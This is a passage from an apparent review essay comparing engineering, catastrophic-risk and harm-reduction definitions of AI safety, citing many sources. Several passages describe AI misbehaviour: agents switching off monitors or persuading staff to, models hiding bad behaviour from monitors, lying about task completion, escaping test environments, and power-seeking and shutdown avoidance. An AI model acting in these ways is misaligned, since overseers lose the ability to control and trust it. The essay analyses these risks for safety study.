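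The Boeing 737 MAX is one example. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was acceptable because it had worked well in the KC-46, a military tanker. But the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. The subsystem's good record in the tanker was poor evidence about how it would perform in the MAX, just as a chatbot's good record with office workers is poor evidence about how it will affect children.

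In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) suggest that designers use AI for a car's cruise control and blind-spot warnings, and simpler technology for the functions that prevent accidents. Sensors could follow a cable under the road to keep the car in its lane, while radar and a few fixed rules could prevent collisions. If the AI performs badly, the safety functions step in more often and the journey becomes annoying for the passengers. The AI then has a reliability problem, like a railway signal that keeps sticking at red. Since the safety functions do not rely on the AI, engineers could even let it keep learning while the car is in use.

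Many systems have no separate safety function. For these, Winther and Fredriksen propose a monitor that watches the system and hands control back to an older, conventional controller when danger approaches. Engineers must then establish three things:

- The monitor notices the danger and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
- The older controller can keep the system safe from that point.
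- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the older controller fail.

This works only if the system changes slowly enough. *AI Safety* (Habli and McDermid, 2024) describes the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software misclassified her and misjudged her path, and by the time it predicted a crash, it could no longer avoid one automatically.

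*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is the best-known statement of this position. It compares building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Such a model is hard to build because the same answer can be helpful or harmful. A plan of a building's exits is useful to both a fire officer and a burglar, and the model may have no information about which of them is asking.

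O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting where people use it. This claim about where to make repairs is compatible with the engineers' position, since Dobbe is discussing what an assessor has to examine before calling something safe. Boeing could have made the 737 MAX safer by changing one subsystem, even though safety was a property of the whole aircraft and its crew.

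The 2004 taxonomy is also less strict than Dobbe about what can be called safe. Avižienis and colleagues treat every component as a system with its own boundary and environment, so an engineer could assess a model by itself. The engineer would still have to state the environment, because the taxonomy requires specifications to set acceptable failure rates for "a given use environment".

### Agents that act in many settings

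A chatbot's bad advice usually causes harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent acts by itself. The same model may also work in a bank, in a hospital and on a programmer's computer. Its developer cannot examine all these settings, but the model behaves in many of the same ways in each.

Suppose an agent sometimes uses a password without authorization. For each setting s, let nₛ be the number of tasks, pₛ the chance that the agent does this during a task, and qₛ the chance that doing so causes harm. The expected number of harmful incidents across all settings is Σ nₛpₛqₛ. The model strongly influences pₛ, while qₛ depends mostly on the setting.

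Suppose model A misuses a password in 1 task in 1,000 and model B in 1 task in 100. If each performs 10,000 tasks in a payments office where one misuse in ten causes harm, we would expect one harmful incident from A and ten from B. On a sealed test computer, where a misused password can do no damage, we would expect none from either.

The engineers are strictly right that neither model has a level of safety that applies everywhere. But B is more dangerous than A wherever misused passwords can do harm, so it would be strange to forbid calling A the safer model. If A behaved better in banks and worse in hospitals, neither could be called safer in general, because the answer would depend on how many tasks each model did in each place.

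Agents also make it harder to keep an AI system safe with external safeguards. Winther and Fredriksen limit their paper to controlling physical systems and exclude interaction with people. A cruise control cannot rewrite the rules for avoiding collisions, but an agent that can run commands might be able to switch off its monitor or persuade an employee to do it. Engineers can put the monitor beyond the agent's reach and delay actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. Where these measures are not possible, they have to know what the model tends to do, and its behaviour becomes part of the evidence that the whole system is safe.

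Some safety engineers already use the word "safety" both for concerns specific to a particular setting and for concerns that go beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the first kind "downstream" and the second "upstream".

### Borrowed terms

Khlaaf also warns that terms from safety and security engineering can make an AI system seem better tested than it is. The main example is "red teaming." In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack. Probing a model for harmful answers is closer to what Khlaaf calls boundary or stress testing, in which engineers try extreme inputs to discover unknown ways of failing. A customer who hears that a company has "red teamed" its model may wrongly assume that the company can detect an attack.

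The same can happen with methods. Some AI researchers have adopted failure modes and effects analysis, which comes from hardware engineering. Engineers consider how each part of a machine could fail and use measured rates of random failure. Software does not wear out at random; a design mistake produces the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. Khlaaf argues that measuring random failures does not uncover such mistakes. A failure rate for a language model may look like one for a relay without being based on comparable measurements.

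A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* suggests a limit to this argument. The commenter imagines a metal rod that meets a safety standard for car parts, and the same rod in a world without that standard. A car with the rod is equally safe in both cases, but using the rod without a standard would be unwise. Likewise, a developer who misuses the term "red teaming" does not make a model more dangerous, but does make it harder for other people to judge the model.

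That is still serious in a field that defines dependability by whether trust is justified. But Khlaaf says only that borrowed terms can mislead people, and gives no case of a customer or regulator who was misled. Cybersecurity took "red team" from military exercises, so borrowing a term does not have to cause confusion. Developers could solve much of the problem by describing what they tested and what they found, whatever they call the testing.

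### Which harms count

Engineers who want to keep the traditional concept disagree about which harms it covers. Habli and McDermid compare five options using six scenarios. The traditional option covers physical and psychological harm to people and physical damage to property and the environment. The refined option adds ethical problems, such as bias, that end in physical, psychological or environmental harm. The fourth option adds other social harms that directly cause such an outcome, and the fifth also includes those that cause it indirectly.

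| Scenario | Broad | Traditional | Refined | Direct causes | Indirect causes too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car misreads stop signs and crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health screening works less well for patients with dark skin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An advice system weakens trust in doctors' judgement | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fake news weakens confidence in regulators | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
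| A sentencing system makes racially biased recommendations | Yes | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Generated content undermines confidence in an election | Yes | No | No | No | Perhaps |

Habli and McDermid prefer the last option because they think the broad one might overwhelm current safety methods and the traditional one leaves out too much. The screening scenario shows why. Suppose 900 patients with light skin and 100 with dark skin have a disease, and the old service misses 10% of each group, or 100 people in total. A new AI service misses 8% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 72 plus 20, for a total of 92. The new service is safer on average but misses twice as many patients with dark skin as the old one. An engineer who asks to whom a risk is acceptable has to look at both groups, so the ordinary engineering definition covers some of the concern about bias.

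*Risk of What?*, a draft by Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), sets a different boundary, although Habli and McDermid are among its ten authors. The draft would include psychological harm even without physical injury. For example, clinicians may burn out sooner if an AI system called Dora takes over a health service's routine telephone consultations and leaves them with only the difficult cases. The draft would exclude systemic harms, such as discrimination and damage to democracy, except presumably where these lead to physical or psychological harm. On that reading, it is compatible with the option that Habli and McDermid prefer.

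One practical reason they give is that existing methods cannot identify or evaluate systemic harms well, because these harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy. They also worry about overloading the discipline, and quote Albergotti's comparison with the American workplace safety agency, which nobody asks to prevent discrimination at work as well.

The practical reason is a weak argument about what safety means. Safety engineers once paid little attention to environmental damage, but later included it in their work and worked with specialists to assess it. The boundary is also less clear than it looks, because Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, including frustration and sadness. A person who spends extra years in prison because of a biased recommendation suffers distress. Fearnley and colleagues can reply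 that a system is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable, but a court might well find this risk unacceptable. The traditional concept alone therefore does not settle whether biased sentencing is a safety matter.

### Research that is not engineering

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini object to making AI safety a branch of safety engineering. They would define it to include all research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They point out that the engineering definition would exclude theoretical work on how advanced AI might behave, philosophical work on what alignment means, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. All of these could prevent harm without using an engineer's methods.

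The objection works against anyone who defines the field by its methods, but Habli defines safety by the result. A licence that kept a dangerous model off the market would reduce the risk of harm from its use. System safety was never only technical either. Dobbe quotes Leveson's description of the discipline, which includes "political and social processes" and the effects of the legal system. One can therefore keep the engineers' meaning of safety and still count a lawyer's or philosopher's work as safety research.

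Theoretical work on future machines is harder to fit within the engineering meaning, but engineers regularly analyse hazards in things that do not exist yet. The designers of the Atlas missile silos, for example, would have needed to imagine a crew lowering a fuelled missile before any crew had tried it. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk from hypothetical inventions, especially when these distract from how harm arises in real systems. However, the engineering meaning gives no reason to ignore a future system if somebody can describe it well enough to identify a hazard.

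A definition of safety based on "use" may also exclude harm that occurs during development. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, criticizes many proposed policies for failing to confront the realities of "safely creating powerful AI". Avižienis and colleagues separate a system's development from its use, which begins when somebody accepts it for service. If an agent broke out of a test environment and damaged a hospital's computers, the harm would occur before use in that sense. Habli could cover such cases, without any loss to engineers, by adding "development" to the definition.

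## The case for reserving the term for catastrophic risk

Under the engineering definitions, a single car crash is a safety failure. Some people who work on advanced AI want a name for preventing much larger harms, those that would devastate humanity or could never be undone. They disagree on the name, but some use "AI safety" itself in this narrow sense, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the "Catastrophic Conception". One example they give is a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, in which "the AI safety problem" is that sufficiently advanced systems may threaten human survival or permanently disempower people.

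The AI researcher Andrew Critch works on extinction risk but objects to reserving "AI safety" for catastrophic risk. In a podcast interview transcribed in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), he says people used the term as a euphemism for preventing extinction and ended up telling each other that "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) instead uses "existential safety", a term Krueger later said people had promoted to counter the dilution of "AI safety". Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* treats AI safety as the general category, covering both self-driving cars and superintelligence, and existential safety as an extreme special case.

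Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti in 2024 that people should "be more precise" and talk about deepfakes if that is what worries them. Yudkowsky wanted one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' loans fair. Neither said in the article which project should keep the word "safety". Aguirre guessed that people would soon start using other adjectives.

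More recently, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider only "severe harm" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, meaning incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", though they say other risks are also important. Like Critch and Aguirre, they do not ask others to stop using "safety" for smaller harms, so most of the arguments below are for giving catastrophic risk its own name.

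### How bad a catastrophe has to be

The 2004 taxonomy defines safety as the absence of "catastrophic consequences", but its threshold for catastrophe is much lower than the narrow meaning's. Avižienis and colleagues rank failures by severity, using levels that differ from one application to another and generally giving each level a maximum acceptable probability. The levels range from minor failures, whose harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic failures, whose harm is at least orders of magnitude greater than that benefit.

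Suppose a train journey is worth £10,000 to its passengers (the figures here are invented). If a signal sticks at red and the delays cost them £8,000, the failure is minor. A collision that does £20 million of harm costs 2,000 times what the journey was worth, so it is catastrophic even though almost everyone in the country is unaffected.

Definitions of existential safety measure harm relative to humanity as a whole, regardless of the system's benefits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers catastrophes that permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, for example by causing extinction. The table applies four thresholds to three disasters that a faulty AI system might cause.

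| Definition | Threshold | Collision that kills ten people | Pandemic that kills ten million, followed by recovery | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Harm orders of magnitude above the benefit of correct service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues | Significant harm to humanity | No | Probably | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential | No | No | Yes |
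| Critch and Krueger | Extinction | No | No | Yes |

Reserving "safety" for existential risk has an awkward consequence, which is that a pandemic that killed ten million people would not count. Critch calls such dangers "societal-scale risks" and wants people to work on them too. Critch and Krueger chose extinction as their threshold because it is fairly concrete and most people agree that it would be bad.

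Soares (2022), in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, adds a probability to the threshold. Following Yudkowsky, Soares calls an AGI safe if releasing it has at most a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. Soares does not find that risk acceptable, but expects humanity to destroy itself with misaligned AGI, and thinks that anyone who could get a useful system down to 50% could easily reduce the danger much further. "Safe" here means that researchers have solved most of the problem, whereas Lowrance and the IEC use it to mean that the remaining risk is acceptable.

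### Severity and priority

One argument for separating catastrophic risk from other concerns is that the most severe risks should get priority. There are about eight billion people, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. Critch and Krueger quote Jason Matheny's argument that markets neglect such risks because no individual benefits perceptibly from paying to reduce them. In *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023), Krueger similarly calls safety a common good in which developers have too little incentive to invest. A separate name could help protect work that companies would otherwise not fund.

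However, we cannot tell from the severity of an outcome which research would prevent it. Critch scored research areas out of ten for how much they help existential safety, and he calls the scores "entirely subjective". Making models robust to unfamiliar inputs scored 1, fairness 6 and accountability 8. He points out that companies already have strong reasons to work on robustness because they need it to sell products. He thinks fairness research makes AI easier to govern, because it helps show that society can make demands of AI companies that are technically possible to meet. If Critch is right, someone who cares only about preventing extinction still has a reason to fund research on fairness, which a narrow definition of "AI safety" might exclude.

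### Systems that work against their developers

Another argument is that loss of control requires different methods from everyday harms. Shah and colleagues group risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. If an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance, they call this a mistake. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. They call a model misaligned if it gives an answer that it knows to be wrong but that stands up to human scrutiny. Against misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. But unlike a worn relay, a model may learn to hide its bad behaviour if developers use the monitor's alarms to train it.

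Engineers also usually learn from accidents, which they could not do after extinction. If AI systems carry out an operation n times, and each operation has an independent chance p of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Critch calculates that for a million operations, even a 55% chance of avoiding catastrophe requires each operation to be about 99.99994% safe. Shah and colleagues say that severe risks need a "radically different" approach because developers cannot wait to observe them before deciding what to do.

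These are separate reasons, and only the second depends on how large the harm is. A model may also lie about something trivial, such as whether it finished a task, and developers would use much the same monitoring to catch it. Shah and colleagues say their risk areas "apply to harms from AI in general". The need for special methods is therefore a good reason to separate deliberate deception from honest mistakes, but a weaker reason to separate large harms from small ones.

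### The political argument

Some people also worry that a term that covers so much is easy to dismiss. An attendee at a March 2024 meeting of a White House advisory committee told Albergotti about a concern that grouping content moderation with biological weapons would make AI safety synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI". Alondra Nelson, who defended the broad meaning, replied that the wider issues had "some bipartisan support".

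In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names, which partly supports the worry. But both institutes kept working on weapons and cyberattacks, so the controversy seems to have damaged the word more than the work on catastrophic risk.

People can also easily dismiss a narrow term if they associate it with one unlikely-sounding story. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people find it implausible that a superintelligent machine would go rogue, and so mistakenly dismiss existential risk as a whole.

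### No accidents to count

The severity argument depends on the probability of extinction, and there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate it. Critch and Krueger illustrate the problem with natural disasters, using Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has not happened in n periods, the rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Natural disasters have not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so the rule gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the next century. They call this a naive calculation and treat the result as an upper limit. For a kind of AI that does not yet exist, n is zero, and the rule gives one half only because we have no data.

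In a 2016 survey that Critch and Krueger cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, from machines that outperform people at every task. Burden and colleagues cite an assessment that put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%. These estimates answer different questions, so their agreement is little evidence that either is accurate. Even a small absolute error in such an estimate can greatly change the expected number of deaths. In a population of 8 billion, an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 means 800,000 expected deaths, while a risk of 1 in 10 million means 800.

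Shah and colleagues call the lack of evidence a dilemma, because developers have to prepare for severe harm before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that could cause it. To limit speculation, they focus on capabilities whose development they can foresee and leave new risks from superintelligence to later work. They also assume that AI will not improve in sudden large jumps unless computing power and research effort do too, which would let them test their methods on weaker systems first. This is a reasonable reply, since dependability engineers had already concluded that they could not usefully calculate the probability of accidental design mistakes, and assessed developers' care instead. The lack of accidents makes it hard to say how much priority catastrophic risk deserves, but engineers can still look for ways to prevent it.

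### Premises that many researchers reject

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object that framing AI safety around existential risk drives away researchers who reject its philosophical premises. One premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals will take the same steps to achieve them, such as acquiring money and computing power and avoiding being switched off.

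Burden and colleagues report Ben Garfinkel's objection to this premise. Most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but it does not follow that planes will fly with open windows, because designers choose the combination. Similarly, developers might choose designs that do not seek power, especially if weaker systems give them early warning of the problem. Burden and colleagues answer that the ability to deceive might improve suddenly even if AI in general improves gradually, so developers might not get that warning.

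People can take catastrophic risk seriously without settling this dispute. Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give people and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an AGI that does what people want would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's point about recruitment still holds if newcomers do not hear these arguments. Critch and Krueger themselves say that sensational reporting and AI risk's origins in science fiction have deterred some academics.

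### The boundary between large and small harms

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the catastrophic conception separates research that belongs together. They write that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. Also, if two teams ran similar experiments on a present-day model, only the team that said its results would apply to future systems could claim to be doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping, because the researchers who make that claim about future systems are mostly those who already accept the catastrophic conception.

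Cyberattacks are another example. The same jailbreak might help one criminal shut down a clinic's computers and another attack a national power grid. The developer has to fix the same weakness in both cases, and the size of the harm depends largely on the criminal's choice of target.

Some people might worry that work on catastrophes would lose priority without its own term. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would still come first, but only if it reduced harm more than other work, and they suspect it would not. A defender of the narrow view could fairly respond that this comparison favours harms that already have recorded victims over harms that have not happened yet. That would be a reason to set aside some money for catastrophic risk, which funders can do whatever the work is called. Critch's scheme also avoids most of the gatekeeping, because an experiment can count as AI safety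 research whether or not it helps to prevent extinction.

### From "safety" to "alignment" to "existential safety"

People concerned about extinction have changed their vocabulary several times. "AI safety" gave them a respectable way to discuss the subject when, as Critch recalls, it was hard to talk about AI's negative outcomes at all. But with that term, listeners could no longer tell whether a speaker meant extinction or car crashes.

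"AGI safety" avoids that confusion by naming the kind of system, so it excludes today's cars. But it ties the subject to a particular level of ability, and Critch and Krueger think AI could cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. The term also doesn't always refer to a separate subject, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the AI researcher Sam Bowman used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably in 2022.

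In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a post from no later than April 2026, Krueger says that people coined "alignment" for the technical problem of making an AI system share your goals closely enough that you can safely delegate to it. Many AI researchers doubted that this was a real problem until GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French if a user first typed a list of other fruits with their translations, but it did not reliably follow instructions. Alignment techniques turned such models into products that anyone could use.

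The word "alignment" became popular, but it came to mean little more than getting language models to do what people want. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complains that researchers are now solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". In 2022, Soares preferred "alignment" to "safety" because "safety" could suggest a harmless but useless machine or a refusal to take any risks. He already expected to need another word.

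The word "alignment" can also make a technical solution sound sufficient. Krueger points out that developers would still need to establish that a system was aligned, and that it might be aligned with a company that cared only about profit. Critch compares the problem to pollution from cars, which get each driver to work on time but leave everyone breathing the exhaust. AI systems that each serve their own users faithfully could likewise do great harm together.

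"Existential safety" names the outcome to be avoided, so it can include laws and treaties as well as technical work. In a comment quoted in *Don't call it AI alignment*, Rob Bensinger calls "AGI existential safety" the most popular term that is relatively unambiguous. Critch acknowledges, however, that "AI safety" may be more useful for building coalitions. People who use "existential safety" also disagree about its scope. Critch and Krueger limited it to extinction in 2020, but Critch's later definition includes any risk of comparable moral significance. Anyone using the later definition has to decide which other futures would be as bad as extinction, a debate Critch had hoped to avoid.

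## The case for counting every harm as a safety matter

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a definition they call the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. The definition applies regardless of the size of the harm or the method used to prevent it, so it includes research on hate speech as well as research on machines that might escape human control. Because it covers development, it also includes research on harm that occurs before anyone uses a system, such as harm to the workers who process its training data.

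They say they are not interested in terminology for its own sake. The boundaries of a field affect what its researchers read, whom they work with and which of them politicians consult, so a badly drawn boundary can do practical harm.

### The professed concept and the applied one

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if shown it. Yet these researchers often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal or as someone else's subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe this mismatch using a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. People's "manifest" concept is the one they believe they are applying, while their "operative" concept is the one that determines how they use the word. A club that claims to be open to everybody but admits only its members' friends has the same mismatch.

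One example is Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. Most of the cited evidence consists of definitions and mission statements like this one, so it shows more about how people describe the field than about which projects they fund.

*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) suggests how a narrow concept of safety might persist. At the workshop, held at Stanford in November 2023, Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described a close-knit community with its own forums, career advice, forecasting sites and prizes. One forum, the Alignment Forum, substitutes for a journal and accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts.

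### Two purposes for a concept

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. It starts from the purposes people need a concept for, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose two.

The concept of AI safety should explain what unites the field's typical research. Some philosophers ask whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, while some programmers build detectors for unusual inputs. Their methods have little in common, but both groups are trying to prevent harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a narrower concept would exclude work that plainly belongs, since most technical safety research is about present-day models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A wider concept would include projects that do not aim to reduce harm, and it is hard to see what would then unite the field.

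The concept should also help to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini claim that a concept affects harm indirectly, by influencing which projects get priority and which experts are heard. They imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to do best, because the other two would pass over some projects that could have prevented harm.

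Proponents of counting every harm as a safety matter argue that researchers on bias and researchers on catastrophe should publish in the same places, and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also argue that people who study toxic language should follow research on models' internal workings, and that people who study deception by AI should learn from work on misinformation.

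The argument about unity is weakened by the definition's dependence on a project's aim. If a team makes a chatbot more accurate and explains that wrong answers hurt people, its work would count as AI safety, but identical work by a team that wanted to sell more subscriptions would not. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition therefore partly shares the problem they found in the catastrophic conception, where whether an experiment counts can depend on how researchers present it.

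### What reducing harm leaves out

Although this definition is broad, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say it does not include all ethical work on AI, and they list several kinds of research that it excludes.

- Legitimacy. Suppose a city replaces its elected planning board with an AI system that makes slightly better decisions. Residents could still ask who gave the system that power, even if it harmed nobody.
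- Justice for people who have already suffered harm. A woman whom a model wrongly refused a benefit may want an explanation, an appeal and her money. Fixing the model for future applicants gives her none of these.
- Human flourishing. Some researchers want to use AI to create new forms of political representation, which is a benefit to pursue more than a harm to avoid.

In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Tasioulas gives a more general reason why harm cannot be the only concern. He argues that ethics involves many values, and that procedures matter as well as the outcomes they produce.

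The boundary is not very firm, though, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not define harm. They say that questions about power do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, but they also list the "private concentration of power and resources" among the topics that clearly belong to AI safety.

Fairness is the hardest case because it often concerns how one group's treatment compares with another's. They want bias included, yet they acknowledge a debate about whether harm reduction can capture work on fairness at all. For example, the bank in the earlier comparison with the dependability taxonomy wrongly refused 2% of creditworthy applicants from group A and 20% from group B. The table shows three changes the bank might make.

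| Option | Wrongly refused in group A (of 800) | Wrongly refused in group B (of 200) | Total | B's refusal rate compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 | 40 | 56 | 10 times as high |
| Fewer mistakes for A only | 8 | 40 | 48 | 20 times as high |
| More mistakes for A | 160 | 40 | 200 | Equal |
| Fewer mistakes for B | 16 | 4 | 20 | Equal |

Making fewer mistakes for group A reduces harm but doubles the disparity. The disparity would disappear if the system made more mistakes for group A, but nobody would benefit. Counting unequal treatment as itself a harm to group B would make unfairness harmful by definition, and the claim that fairness research reduces harm would then be uninformative.

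The conflict may be rarer in practice than it appears in the table, because most people who work on fairness would choose the last option, which also does the least harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also allow one project to belong to several fields. Research on the bank's model could count as safety work because it prevents wrongful refusals, and as work on justice because it makes the model treat the two groups alike.

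### The political version

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published a few months before the Bletchley summit, Lazar and Nelson (2023) made a more political case for defining safety broadly. They noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the new models. Lazar and Nelson feared that companies and governments were prioritizing a technical agenda that could not answer the critical questions. They counted threats to social justice and democracy as safety matters because they believed people use unchecked digital technologies to gain power and money at others' expense.

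This version goes further than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's because it puts questions about power at the centre of safety. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) has since examined companies' statements about generative AI safety as "artifacts of power".

One argument for bringing more people into AI safety comes from the technical agenda. As Valenzuela and Harding report, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell considered an agent who cares about several things but can tell a machine to maximize only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the machine eventually makes the agent's situation arbitrarily bad because it takes resources from the things the agent left out. At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the mathematics stays the same if a different person cares about each thing.

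Suppose a city has 90 buses, 30 for each of three districts, and a scheduling system learns only from complaints in the north and the south. It can keep improving its score by moving buses out of the east, until the north and south have 45 each and the east has none. People in the east lose the service they had. Members of the audience asked how well the result applies to real systems, since it assumes that the things people care about are independent. If every bus from north to south had to pass through the east, for example, the east would keep its service.

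Some companies have asked outsiders which values their models should follow. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and propose new ones. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's and scored slightly better on a test of bias. Researchers at Google DeepMind held focus groups with women and members of three ethnic minorities in the United States, and the resulting rules also differed from those that developers had written.

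Anyone who cares only about harm would judge these projects by how the models behave. The workshop's audience also asked whether a private company should be running a democratic exercise at all, and whether requiring consensus favours the majority. Those questions would remain even if a model scored perfectly for bias, so the political version of the broad view needs a concept of legitimacy as well as one of harm.

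### The sociotechnical version

Lazar and Nelson called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which means studying a technology together with the people and institutions around it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a three-layer method of evaluation, with misinformation as an example.

- Capability. How often does the system produce false statements? Evaluators can use automated tests or ask people to provoke mistakes.
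- Human interaction. Do people believe the false statements? That depends on who is using the system, for what purpose, and whether the product labels its output as artificial.
- Systemic impact. Does public knowledge or trust in the media suffer? That depends partly on social norms and on whether a society has institutions that check facts.

A model could therefore do badly at the capability layer but cause little harm if its users check what it writes. A model that seldom makes mistakes could still cause a lot of harm, because many people may trust it when it is wrong. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, because the layers are not steps in a sequence.

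Weidinger and colleagues base their approach on Leveson's system safety, particularly the idea that harm depends on context. This is why Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who reject the engineering conception of safety, treat the paper as suggesting it. But Weidinger and colleagues apply this engineering approach to stereotypes, misinformation and environmental damage as well as physical danger. Someone can therefore count many kinds of harm as safety matters and still think like a safety engineer.

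Another good reason to consider different harms together is that reducing one can worsen another. For example, a filter that removes toxic language can remove a disproportionate amount of text from or about some groups. A team responsible only for toxicity might count the filter as a success and miss the damage that a team responsible for representation would see. Working in a shared field makes the two teams more likely to talk to each other, though that field wouldn't have to be called safety.

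Later writers have asked who should set the standard for each context. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that people outside the companies that develop models often have the expertise needed to reduce harm legitimately. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* recommends that people deliberate and negotiate over safety criteria in the settings where they use a system.

### A list of all values

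The obvious objection to such a broad concept is that it covers everything anyone cares about. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), a collection of reactions to the Bletchley summit, Tasioulas remarked that the declaration stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli interpret this as a worry that AI safety will become overloaded and vague. But Tasioulas also hoped that the stretching was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been "unduly restrictive", though he wondered whether "safety" was just a neutral word that rival factions could agree on.

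A longer article in The Conversation makes the complaint about vagueness more specific, calling the declaration's priorities a "highly unstructured list of concerns". The list separates privacy from human rights and fairness from ethics, and it includes human oversight, which is a process rather than a value. A government could sign such a list without deciding what to do when two items conflict.

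Albergotti is more worried about overload. He asks readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs, make sure every product is safe and cut carbon emissions. No single agency or profession could manage all of that, and he thinks the people who guard against nuclear accidents should not also decide whether image generators show enough ethnic diversity.

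Albergotti's comparison is a strong argument against giving every problem to one agency, but a weaker one against using one name. "Public health" covers both clean water and vaccination, even though different specialists handle them. The comparison is a stronger objection to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical advice that companies stop separating ethics teams from safety teams. A merged team would need both kinds of expertise, and its managers would still have to divide the work.

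Harding and Kirk-Giannini can answer the charge that they include all values in safety by noting that they exclude research on legitimacy, justice and flourishing. That answer is harder for Lazar and Nelson to give, because they explicitly include social justice and democracy.

Other critics object to calling the whole subject "safety". Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, said during the Bletchley summit that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, noted that many people applauded her for mentioning current harms, but that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". According to The Conversation's article, the label can make the subject look like a technical problem for experts in industry and government, when the public should have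 a say.

### Whether a broader concept reduces harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's second purpose depends on the causal claim that researchers who adopt the broader concept will prevent more harm. They support this claim by reasoning about imaginary communities and offer no measurements.

Part of the reasoning is sound as mathematics. Let W be all the projects that might reduce harm from AI, N a smaller set within W, and v(x) the harm that project x would prevent. The best project in W must be at least as good as the best in N, because every project in N is also in W:

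max v(x) over N ≤ max v(x) over W.

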